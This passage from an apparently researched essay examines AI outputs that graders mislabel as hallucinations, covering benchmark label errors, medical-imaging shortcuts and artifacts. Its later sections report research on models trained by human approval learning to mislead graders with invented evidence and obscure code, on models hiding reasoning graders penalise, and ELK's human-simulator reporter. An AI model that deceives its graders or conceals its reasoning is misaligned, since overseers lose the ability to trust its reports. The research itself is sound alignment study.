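The annotators then used the article, Wikipedia and Google to check the 1,869 model summaries with unsupported content. Even for the best model, only 7.8% of all summaries had unsupported content and were true, out of the 73.1% that had unsupported content. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of the material from outside the articles was wrong.

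The count was strict because a summary passed only if all three annotators judged all of it true. In one example from the paper, a summary correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article does not mention. But it also names a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist, so the summary as a whole is false.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, judged each name, place, date and number separately. They took 800 summaries that a newer model, BART, had written of articles from the same BBC collection:

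| Item in the summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not in the article, and false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

Just over half of the items from outside the article were true. In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The annotators searched online to check whether each item was true. If they found nothing, they counted the item as false, so a few of the 421 items counted as false may be true.

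The team also looked for a way to tell true items from false ones without a search. One language model estimated the probability of an item given only the rest of the summary, and another estimated it given the article as well. False items tended to get low probabilities from both models. True items tended to get a high probability from the second model even when the article did not contain them, presumably because a speech to the European Parliament by a Mr Juncker is a strong clue to his job.

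A simple classifier using these two numbers, and whether the item appeared in the article, correctly classified 91% of items as true or false. A rule that treated everything missing from the article as false got 81% right. The classifier was less reliable on the difficult items. When it labeled something a true addition, it was right 61% of the time, and it identified only 56% of the false additions.

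Many of the true additions seem to have come from the BBC training articles. A model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles often gave them a low probability. The items with the largest gap between the two models appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar BBC training examples, but only 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN and Daily Mail ones. BART's training data therefore probably contained support for these statements that an annotator comparing the summary with its article would not see.

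Some later tests account for such additions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes one, FaithBench, in which annotators label an addition "benign" if general knowledge supports it but the article does not.

### Correct answers that were longer than the key

Question-answering tests usually supply a short reference answer, and another language model often grades the responses. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) examined how such a grader treats a correct answer that adds a true detail. They collected 900 answers from three small models. A human annotator counted an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim. By that standard, 401 answers were hallucinations and 499 were not.

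The researchers then gave the same answers to model graders under two rules. The strict rule accepted only what the reference supported. The factual rule matched the human annotator's, so a detail missing from the reference was acceptable unless it was false. Adding up the published counts for the three small models gives these totals:

| Grader | Good answers marked as hallucinations, strict / factual rule | Hallucinations missed, strict / factual rule |
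|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 / 76 | 4 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 / 58 | 15 / 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 / 54 | 43 / 58 |

GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the good answers under the strict rule and 15% under the factual rule, but it missed more real hallucinations under the factual rule. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less between the rules, so capable graders can apply the same strict instruction very differently. Removing the extra details from answers graded under the strict rule lowered the share of good answers rejected from 52.9% to 23.2%.

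The reference answer can also be wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up SimpleQA, the set of factual questions used by both Kalai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. They removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then dropped 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed with each other or with the reference answer. Some answers that earlier studies using SimpleQA counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

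Haas and colleagues also found answers that the automatic grader marked inconsistently across ten gradings. One question asked who governed Assam from February 16 to May 27, 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until May 1950, and this correction to the question led to the inconsistent marks.

### Objects that the labelers missed

POPE is a widely used test of whether models invent objects in photographs. Its 500 photographs come from MSCOCO, an older collection in which people were supposed to label every object from 80 categories. Each photograph has six questions about whether it contains a certain object, three about labeled objects and three about unlabeled ones. If a model answers "yes" about an unlabeled object, the test counts the object as invented.

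For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people relabeled all the photographs in the POPE benchmark. They found that 1.7% of the original "no" labels were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The original labelers had overlooked people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in some coleslaw. POPE would have counted a model's correct report of the carrot as a hallucination.

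Errors in the other direction were more common. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Labelers had called parsley broccoli and a scooter a motorcycle, so POPE scored models as correct for reporting objects that were not there. Correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of invented objects for most models when POPE had picked the unlabeled objects at random. The number fell slightly when POPE had picked objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a chair near a table.

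The corrections also changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. POPE ranks models by F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of objects in the images that it finds.

| Model | Original rank (F1) | Corrected rank (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 (90.1%) | 10 (91.3%) |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 (89.9%) | 1 (94.2%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 (89.3%) | 16 (89.8%) |
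| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 (88.7%) | 2 (94.1%) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 (87.4%) | 4 (92.9%) |

Only 1.4 points had separated the top twelve models, so modest corrections could change a model's rank considerably. The old labels also favored models that tended to answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, compared with 46% for Ovis2-4B.

### Using models' "wrong" answers to find errors

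When several models disagree with an answer key, the key may be wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used such disagreements to check the labels on 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each label recorded whether an accompanying document supported the statement. Four models judged the statements, and a model then ran three checks on the reasoning behind any verdict that conflicted with the label. This left 344 statements for people to review. The reviewers found that 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous, and the models were wrong on only 68.

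In one benchmark of news summaries, a review reduced the number of statements labeled unsupported from 47 to 21 and found another 12 ambiguous. One of the 12 depended on knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United. A model connected the two names and labeled the statement supported, but an annotator who did not know the nickname could easily have disagreed.

Answer keys in physics have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks. These were all the questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in a set of test runs. The physicists blamed the model for only 12 of the failures. In 95 cases, the model's answer was correct and the grader had failed to recognize it. For a question about the tension in a rope, the model gave P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18,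 which are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model zero.

In the other 143 cases, the question or its answer key was faulty. Some of these questions lacked information needed to answer them, so the model was not necessarily right in every case.

The most extreme correction is in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which revises its own earlier finding that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of language-model research were fabricated. The researchers had made errors in extracting and classifying the citations. When they read the reference lists in the surveys' source files, the rate fell to about 0.14%.

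### Evidence not consulted and evidence nobody can perceive

People could have found the missing evidence in nearly all of these cases. They could have confirmed Juncker's title with a search, seen the carrot by looking more closely, and shown that the two rope tensions are equal with a line of algebra. The graders either did not have this evidence or did not use it. The Norwegian mammograms were different, because radiologists who knew where a cancer had later appeared often still saw nothing there.

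A second look can also fail when there is no hidden evidence to find. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They approved 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143, but could not settle the remaining 689. Settling some of these would have required unusual assumptions or specialist knowledge that the reviewers lacked, and the experts disagreed on others. Many of POPE's ambiguous cases depend on definitions. For example, people who can all see a teddy bear may disagree about whether it counts as a bear.

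*From Small to Large* (2026) examined 94 medical questions that all twelve models had failed and on which at least eight had made the same kind of departure from the answer key. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5, with a second reviewer instructed to defend the key, found fault with 59 of the questions. But models trained on similar text may share a misconception, so their agreement cannot replace a check by doctors, and the researchers have released the flagged questions for that purpose.

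Human reviewers can correct a label only if they find the evidence themselves. Suppose a model answering a POPE question had detected an object from traces too faint for anyone to see. The two people who relabeled the photographs would still have marked the object absent, and the model's correct answer would have counted as a hallucination. So the lack of such cases in these audits is only weak evidence that they are rare. The heart and breast studies did not have this limitation, because a later diagnosis can confirm a model's prediction even if no one saw the early sign.

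## How the cases compare and how to tell a real feature from an artifact

A later diagnosis can confirm that a model was right to flag a patient, but it does not show what the flag was based on. The model may have detected an early tumor, or it may only have recognized a clinic that treats many sick people. Predictions based on the clinic can also come true, even though the model has detected nothing in the patient.

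### Signal, noise and artifacts

Researchers who argued about the relabeled photographs mostly considered whether the hidden patterns were noise that a classifier had memorized or signal, a real part of what distinguishes a deer from a cat. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that this leaves out artifacts, which arise when an instrument interacts with the world. Unlike noise, an artifact can help predict new cases, even though it is not a property of the thing being studied.

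One of his examples is lens flare, the streaks and rings that bright light can leave on a photograph. A flare helps predict the position and strength of the light source. But nothing in the scene looks like the flare, and its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. Photographers know this, but a person or model who didn't might report a glowing ring in the sky. That report would be a fabrication based on a predictive pattern.

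Buckner found another example while cycling through a forest in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no visual migraines anywhere else during his stay, so the aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not part of the forest.

But some patterns that people cannot see are real. Many animals have four kinds of color-detecting cells in their eyes, while most people have three. A bird's plumage may look dull to us but have strong contrasts for other birds. These contrasts come from the feathers themselves and may explain why a mating display works. A mammogram could likewise contain a real sign of cancer that no radiologist can see.

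In a later version of the paper, Buckner recommends that if people cannot recognize a predictive feature, they treat it with suspicion until someone has explained where it comes from. An explanation can also help people use an artifact or remove it. For example, weather forecasters use the Doppler effect, the change in frequency when a source moves, to estimate how fast something is approaching. Engineers traced a checkerboard pattern in early AI-generated images to a setting in the step that enlarges the image, and could then reduce the pattern.

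### Why past success does not settle the matter

A pattern that has held in every case so far may still fail in the next one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*). A thing is grue if someone examines it before a future date t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after t would be green if the first statement is true and blue if the second is. Goodman called a description projectible if past cases can support predictions about new ones. "Green" seems projectible and "grue" does not, but it is hard to say why.

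Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. He argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not disqualify it, because whether a word's definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise.

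The same problem arises when a network learns from examples. In the experiment with stars and moons, every star in the training images was star-shaped and was at the top right or bottom left. Both descriptions fitted all the evidence, and the network learned the one based on position, which people would not have projected.

W. V. Quine, another philosopher, thought that people's preference for descriptions like "green" was no accident. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, because it gives us reasonable success in simple predictions. This is a reason to trust the features that stand out to us, but not to reject the others, since our sense of similarity did not evolve for tasks like reading X-rays. Quine expected science to move away from what he called the "animal sense of similarity".

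Human judgment is still a useful guide to what deserves suspicion. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) wrote that shortcuts produce accurate predictions that "lack all face validity", and their beer model did rely on confounders. But predicting race from a chest X-ray seemed just as implausible, and those models kept working at new hospitals. Glocker and colleagues mention a network that predicted patients' pain levels from knee X-rays. This sounds more plausible because a damaged knee can hurt, but someone would still have to check whether the model relied on features of the knee or of the clinic.

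### An artifact for what purpose

Buckner himself raises a serious objection to his proposal, which is that the same pattern can be an artifact for one purpose and not for another. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Next to a sudden jump in the signal, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but does not remove it. In a heart tracing processed this way, the overshoot could help someone time the phases of the heartbeat but seriously mislead someone who needs the true voltage to set a pacemaker.

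Lens flares can also be intentional. One fan counted 721 in the 2009 film *Star Trek*, whose director treated them as part of the scene because he wanted the future to look too bright for the camera to contain.

Researchers' own usage supports the objection. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and recorded why each one considered a correlation spurious. Some papers gave more than one reason:

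| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalize to new data | 126 (44%) |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It is harmful | 80 (28%) |
| A person would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| It is not causal | 12 (4%) |

These standards can conflict. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and how bright the night is. Brightness does not cause tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But Bell and Wang point out that a model could still use it to predict tides fairly well. They also found that researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation should generalize to. No correlation holds under all possible conditions, so unless researchers specify the data, the most popular standard gives little help in deciding whether a correlation is spurious.

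The objection shows that a researcher has to state the question before calling a pattern an artifact. A clinic's marker on a knee X-ray is an artifact if the question is which patients drink beer, but excellent evidence if the question is which clinic took the X-ray. Once the question is fixed, though, the source of the pattern is a matter of fact that researchers can investigate with the six tests below.

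### Prediction at new sites

If one hospital's equipment or habits produced a pattern, the pattern should stop working at other hospitals. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested this with chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain. They trained some models on whole images and others on images with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out.

On other X-rays from the same Spanish hospital, the models trained on images with the lungs removed had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. On X-rays from an American hospital, these figures fell to 0.58 and 0.52. Most of what the models had learned was therefore specific to the Spanish collection.

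But models trained only on the lungs did just as badly at the American hospital, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.55. So failure at another site does not prove that a model relied on an artifact. Different machines, patients or labeling habits can also weaken the link between a real sign and a diagnosis. For example, the Mayo Clinic's heart network missed most cases of weak pumping in Russia at its original threshold, although its scores were still informative.

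Success at a new site can also be misleading if that site shares the source of the artifact, as American hospitals might for race prediction.

### Agreement between independently built models

If several separately trained models have learned the same pattern, it is probably not a quirk of one of them. Buckner recommends a version of this check called triangulation, which sociologists use when no single survey method is fully reliable. They ask the same question with very different methods and trust an answer more if it keeps recurring.

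The methods being compared have to differ in the right way, which is hard to know in advance. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, models trained with labels got about 65% of their normal accuracy from non-robust features alone. Models trained with two methods that need no labels got 14% or less. A researcher who compared only models trained with labels would have found agreement and missed this difference.

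Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images to control a model's answers. Every model trained on those images could learn the pattern, so agreement between models would be weak evidence that a feature is real.

Triangulation can also improve the search for shortcuts. Cajas and colleagues ran 12 detection methods on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three of the methods flagged one every time. When the researchers required at least seven methods to agree, the false alarms disappeared. On real chest X-rays, however, each method produced the same result for age as for race in every model they examined. They think reducing each result to a yes or no hid differences between age and race.

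### A mark in the right place

A model's mark on a mammogram can match the site of a later cancer by luck, so its hit rate should be compared with chance. Suppose a mark covers 5% of the breast in each of two views and lands at random. The chance of a hit in at least one view is then 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. On mammograms taken four years before diagnosis, the Lunit model marked the right spot in 61% of the selected women.

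The real chance rate is probably above 10%, because the models do not place marks at random. For example, they often mark specks of calcium, and cancers may be more common near these specks. A fair comparison would use marks on similar-looking tissue.

A model can also rely on the wrong feature in the right part of an image. Sourget and colleagues trained models to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from photographs of the back of the eye. The models did best with images that showed only the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc removed, they did only slightly better than guessing, or worse. The models therefore seem to rely on the right part of the eye.

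Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the disc with the cup, a hollow at its center. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups of images, the AUC of the disc-only model rose from 0.78 to 1.0. The model was evidently sensitive to size, so a heat map centered on the disc would have been falsely reassuring.

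*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which some heat maps hardly changed after researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers. A map that looks the same for a model that has learned nothing cannot show what a trained model has learned.

### Changing the feature

Buckner also suggests changing a feature to see whether anything else changes. Medication might stop his migraine aura, but it would not alter the forest. But if chemists could use a pattern that a network found in a protein to make the protein fold in a particular way, this would be strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artifact. Buckner acknowledges that this standard may be too strict for some sciences. For example, lowering a fever does not cure pneumonia, but fever is still a real sign of it.

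Researchers who work with stored X-rays cannot change the patient, but they can change the image and see whether a model's answer changes. This shows what the model relies on, which is a different question from what causes the disease. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod for this purpose. It takes an X-ray and a short request, such as "right upper lobe mass", and works in three steps:

1. It compresses the X-ray into a smaller set of numbers and adds random noise to them.
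2. It removes the noise gradually, steering the result toward the request. For this it uses RoentGen, an image generator trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital.
3. It converts the numbers back into an X-ray. Because the process began with the patient's own image, most of the anatomy stays the same.

Two radiology readers, one still a resident, checked 800 RoentMod-edited images without knowing which conditions the researchers had requested. They judged about 93% of the images realistic. Six of the eight conditions appeared in 89% to 99% of the images where they were requested. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and small lung nodules, partly because RoentMod added them less reliably.

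They then took normal X-rays, made six edited copies of each, adding a different condition to each copy, and gave the copies to four existing diagnostic models. Adding one condition also changed the scores for the others, whereas a model that recognizes each disease by its own signs should mainly raise its score for the added condition. Even in the least affected model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the tested conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat signs of one disease as evidence of others, probably because very sick patients often have several.

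To find out whether this could be corrected, the team trained a model on both real and edited X-rays and compared it with an existing model trained only on real X-rays from the same source. The AUC for hernia rose from 0.66 to 0.88 on the Boston X-rays and from 0.78 to 0.90 on the Spanish ones, while the AUC for a lung mass fell slightly on both sets. The new model also had the opposite fault of tending to underestimate other conditions when one was present, because every edited image had exactly one added condition.

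RoentMod sometimes changes more than the researchers requested. Enlarged hearts appeared in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those with other added conditions. So when a diagnostic model raised its score for an enlarged heart, it may have been right.

Cooke and colleagues also warn that the edited images may contain changes that people cannot see. RoentGen learned from X-rays of real patients, in whom some diseases often occur together. An edit that adds a lung mass might also add faint traces of fluid that a radiologist would miss but a model could detect. The model would then score fluid higher because of something in the image, not because it used a shortcut. Researchers could measure the effect of editing alone by using RoentMod to generate another normal X-ray, but this would not reveal traces that appear only with a particular disease.

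### Accounting for known confounders

A prediction may be accurate without adding anything to what is already on the patient's form. Write F for the model's score, Y for the outcome and C for the known confounders, such as age and clinic. The score adds information if

I(F; Y | C) > 0,

which means that it still helps to predict the outcome among people who are alike in C. In the earlier example of two clinics with different drinking habits, the model's score added nothing once the clinic was known.

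Sourget and colleagues made a similar comparison with a simple classifier that used only a patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view. Its AUC was 0.72 for fluid around the lungs and 0.60 for pneumonia. The models trained on images without lungs did better, so they had learned something beyond those three facts. But their images showed no lungs, and the researchers found signs that some models relied on pacemakers and the edges of the image. Outperforming the simple classifier therefore rules out only the confounders included in it.

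Researchers can also adjust for too much. If a weakening heart first slows the electrical signal, adjusting for the speed of that signal removes part of the early warning. An AI model could then fail the test even though it had detected the disease.

Comparing a woman's two breasts avoids some of these difficulties, but it would not account for a difference on one side, such as a scar from an earlier biopsy.

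### Removing the input

The last test is to take away the evidence that a model is supposed to use. If its accuracy barely falls, other clues must be enough to produce the answers. Asadi and colleagues used this test to show that leading models could answer many questions about images without receiving the images.

Sourget and colleagues removed parts of the image instead. Their models trained on whole chest X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. A radiology resident who was given images without lungs found two of the 35 cases of disease in them. The models therefore seemed to be using something that a doctor would not.

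However, blacking out the lungs does not remove all the relevant information. An enlarged heart can remain visible, and the edge of the black area still shows the shape of the lungs. A partly black image is also unlike anything in the training data, so a model may do badly on it for reasons unrelated to the missing part.

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the whole range of a model's answers with and without the image, because answers that do not shift are not based on it. Even a large drop in accuracy when the image is removed shows only that the model was using something in it. The beer models could only have guessed without the knee X-rays, but they relied at least partly on signs of the clinic where the X-rays were taken.

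### The seven groups side by side

The table summarizes the seven groups of cases. Two groups take up two rows each because their cases differ.

| Case | Is there a pattern? | Where does it hold? | Could people have seen it? | Was the output true? | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeled photographs | Yes | Dataset, possibly the world | No | No, the photograph showed a cat and not a deer | A new model's accuracy on untouched photographs |
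| Number lists | Yes | Model and its close relatives | Rarely, and only by counting | Neither, since the output was a preference | Weak or no transfer to unrelated models |
| Heart and breast false alarms | Yes, for some flags | World | Sometimes | False at first, and some came true later | Later diagnoses, marks in the right place and known confounders |
| Race from X-rays | Yes | Several American hospitals, source unknown | No | Usually | New sites |
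| Beer from knee X-rays | Yes | Dataset | Partly, in clinics' markings | Better than guessing | Known confounders |
| Answers about missing images | Yes, in the question | Dataset and partly the world | Often | Answers often, descriptions only by luck | Removing the input |
| Birthdays | No | Nowhere | Nothing to see | Almost never | No test needed |
| Birthplaces from surnames | Yes | Dataset, with similar patterns in the world | Yes | Usually, if the pattern is strong | Prediction for new people |
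| True statements marked as hallucinations | Yes, a record or visible evidence | World | Yes | Yes | Checking the evidence |

### The hardest cases to place

The evidence is mixed on whether the hidden features in the relabeled photographs are real or artifacts. The features predicted the labels of untouched photographs, including a newly collected set, so they were not noise. But the old and new photographs are all small images from the web. If the features came from the way such images are shrunk or compressed, they would be artifacts no matter how many classifiers learned them. The weak results of the methods that need no labels are consistent with artifacts, but also with real features too faint for those methods to learn. Photographing the same animals and vehicles with different cameras and file formats would help settle the question.

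Some of these features may also be poor candidates for projection, even though they predict well. Goh described mixtures of a useful feature and a useless one, which Buckner compares to "grue". The useful part alone would always predict at least as well as the mixture.

Race prediction is hard to classify because it worked at new hospitals, but nobody has identified the source of the pattern. The pattern clearly helps predict which race American patients report, but it may not reflect any difference between their chests. To find out, researchers could X-ray the same volunteers several times, varying the machine, the view and the way staff position them. If the predicted race changed with the procedure, the model would have to be relying partly on how hospitals take X-rays. Editing existing X-rays would provide weaker evidence, because an editing model trained on American images could also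 have confused differences in bodies with differences in procedure.

The difficulty with the heart alarms is the wording of the output. Some of the flagged patients may have had early disease, and others may have had an electrical fault that made later disease more likely, both of which are real features of a patient's heart. "This heart pumps weakly" was false on the day of the scan, but the same score would support "this patient has a higher risk of weak pumping," which could have been true.

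## What happens when graders accept only evidence people can see

If a cardiologist grades the heart network's alarms on the day of the scan, every alarm about a normally pumping heart counts as wrong, including those that later came true. Developers use such grades to choose between models and to train new ones, and this training can make a model rely less on the early sign of illness.

Some graders mark an output right only if they can find evidence for it. As a result, they reject true outputs that rest on features nobody can see, and they accept false outputs that come with plausible evidence.

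### The cost of each error

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs for which a grader can find no support, and 30 of them are true. A grader who accepts only evidence people can see rejects all 100, which excludes 70 false statements but also 30 true ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an output is true, A the cost of accepting a false output, and R the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting the output costs (1 − p)A on average, and rejecting it costs pR. Accepting is cheaper when

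p > A/(A + R).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The grader can't tell the 100 outputs apart, so each has a 30% chance of being true, and the grader should reject them all. If losing a true output is four times as bad as accepting a false one, the threshold drops to 20% and the grader should accept them all. Accepting the 70 false outputs then does 70 units of harm, while rejecting the 30 true ones would do 30 × 4, or 120. If accepting a false output is nine times as bad as losing a true one, the threshold is 90%.

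About 1.2% of the early mammogram flags come before a cancer, so acting on a flag is worthwhile only if a missed warning does at least 80 times as much harm as a needless follow-up.

A grader who rejects every output without visible support ignores p, the probability that an output is true, although there may be ways to estimate it. Suppose the model gives high scores to 20 of the 100 outputs, and 16 of those are true, compared with 14 of the other 80. If accepting a false output is as bad as rejecting a true one, the grader should accept the 20. This would mean accepting 4 false outputs and rejecting 14 true ones, for 18 errors, whereas rejecting all 100 would mean 30. The grader would not need to know why any output was true, but would need a record of how often high-scoring outputs had been true before.

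The figure of 30 is invented, and the real share varies widely between tasks. It is close to zero for strangers' birthdays and about 90% for the birthplaces guessed from surnames in the earlier example, so no single rule about unsupported outputs can suit both.

So far, the grader has at least rejected every false statement. Now suppose the model adds an invented reason to each of the 100 outputs, and the grader cannot tell that the reasons are invented. The grader then accepts all 100, including the 70 that are false. The rule works only if convincing evidence is harder to produce for a false statement than for a true one.

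### What a model can learn from the rule

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People grade a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their grades. Further training adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The score therefore depends on what people believe about an output, and those beliefs can be wrong.

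Suppose a model detects a faint pattern in a mammogram that often comes before cancer. A radiologist who cannot see the pattern grades the model's reports, giving one point for each report they accept and none for the rest. A report of "raised risk" with no reason gets no points, while "normal" gets one. "Raised risk because of a slight distortion in the tissue" gets a point only if the radiologist believes the distortion is there.

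Training would favor the answer "normal", so the model might stop using the pattern. Adversarial training, which also discourages models from using patterns people cannot see, lowered accuracy on Mouton and colleagues' tissue slides by about 12 points.

If "normal" earned only half a point, say because it is less informative, the invented distortion would score higher on average whenever more than half of radiologists believed it. The model would not have to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the graders accept. It would not need a new skill either, since leading models already describe images they never received.

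The model could also keep using the pattern but stop mentioning it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If graders mark down reasoning such as "nothing is visible here, but the texture resembles earlier cancers", the model may leave it out and still give the same answer.

### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general form of this problem. Its example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

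Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But to predict what a tampered camera would show, the predictor would almost have to represent the tampering in some way. The problem is how to extract that information from the predictor.

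An obvious approach is to train an add-on, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the answers for cases simple enough that they are sure what happened, and hope the reporter will also answer correctly in harder cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of events into an answer. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the footage and actions. They agree whenever people can tell what happened. If the camera shows a fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

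Suppose people label 1,000 simple cases correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label and earn the same reward, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If people get three cases wrong, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, because it predicts the graders' answers, including their mistakes. The direct translator matches only 997, so the graders' errors favor the human simulator.

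More cameras or more careful people would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a system that can find sufficiently complicated plans might fool them too. They look for a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find a single plausible counterexample. They say nobody has a good argument that training won't produce the human simulator, though they don't claim that it always will.

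The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a family of proposed remedies that reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, and shows how they could fail. The reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any course of events consistent with the footage, then describe it. Its answers would vary as required without revealing what had happened.

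The diamond example is easier than the mammogram in one way. Everyone understands what it means for a camera to show something false, so an honest reporter could explain the problem in a sentence. A faint texture in breast tissue may have no name, so an honest answer could be no more specific than that images like this one often come before a cancer. A grader who wants visible evidence would reject that too.

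### When two features fit the same labels

In the vault's training data, what is true always matches what a person would believe. Researchers have studied simpler pairs of matching features with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In one example, all the computer code in the training data came with Spanish text, and all the ordinary prose was in English. A classifier trained to separate the two groups could have learned to recognize either the code or the language. When the researchers gave it Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

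They ran such contests between 37 features of text and found that a single strength score for each feature predicted most of the results. After fine-tuning, the stronger feature won in about 92% of the pairs that the researchers had left out when estimating the strengths. The weakest features included whether a passage contained a false claim and whether a reply flattered the user.

This is indirect evidence about the vault. The researchers did not compare truth with human belief, and most of their experiments used one small model. But their results make it risky to assume that a model will learn the intended feature when another fits the labels equally well. They could often steer the fine-tuned model toward the weaker feature by naming it in the prompt. The instruction barely changed how the model represented the passages internally, so it seems that a model's answers can change without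 much change in what it detects.

### What happened when people's approval was the goal

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program, and people with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

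For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People usually wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

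People judged outputs on 250 questions per task, from before and after the training:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before / after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
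| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In one reading test, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

The reading models had invented evidence before the training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterward, it was more persuasive. One model backed a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' tests. One such program failed nearly three-quarters of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed fewer than half, but it had a mistake that was easy to spot.

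When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

These were small models, with about 7 billion weights, and the judges worked under time limits. Anyone with enough time could have seen the evidence that would have exposed the false answers. The experiment shows how a model can learn to support falsehoods with plausible evidence, but it does not test what happens to true outputs that rest on features people cannot see.

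### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

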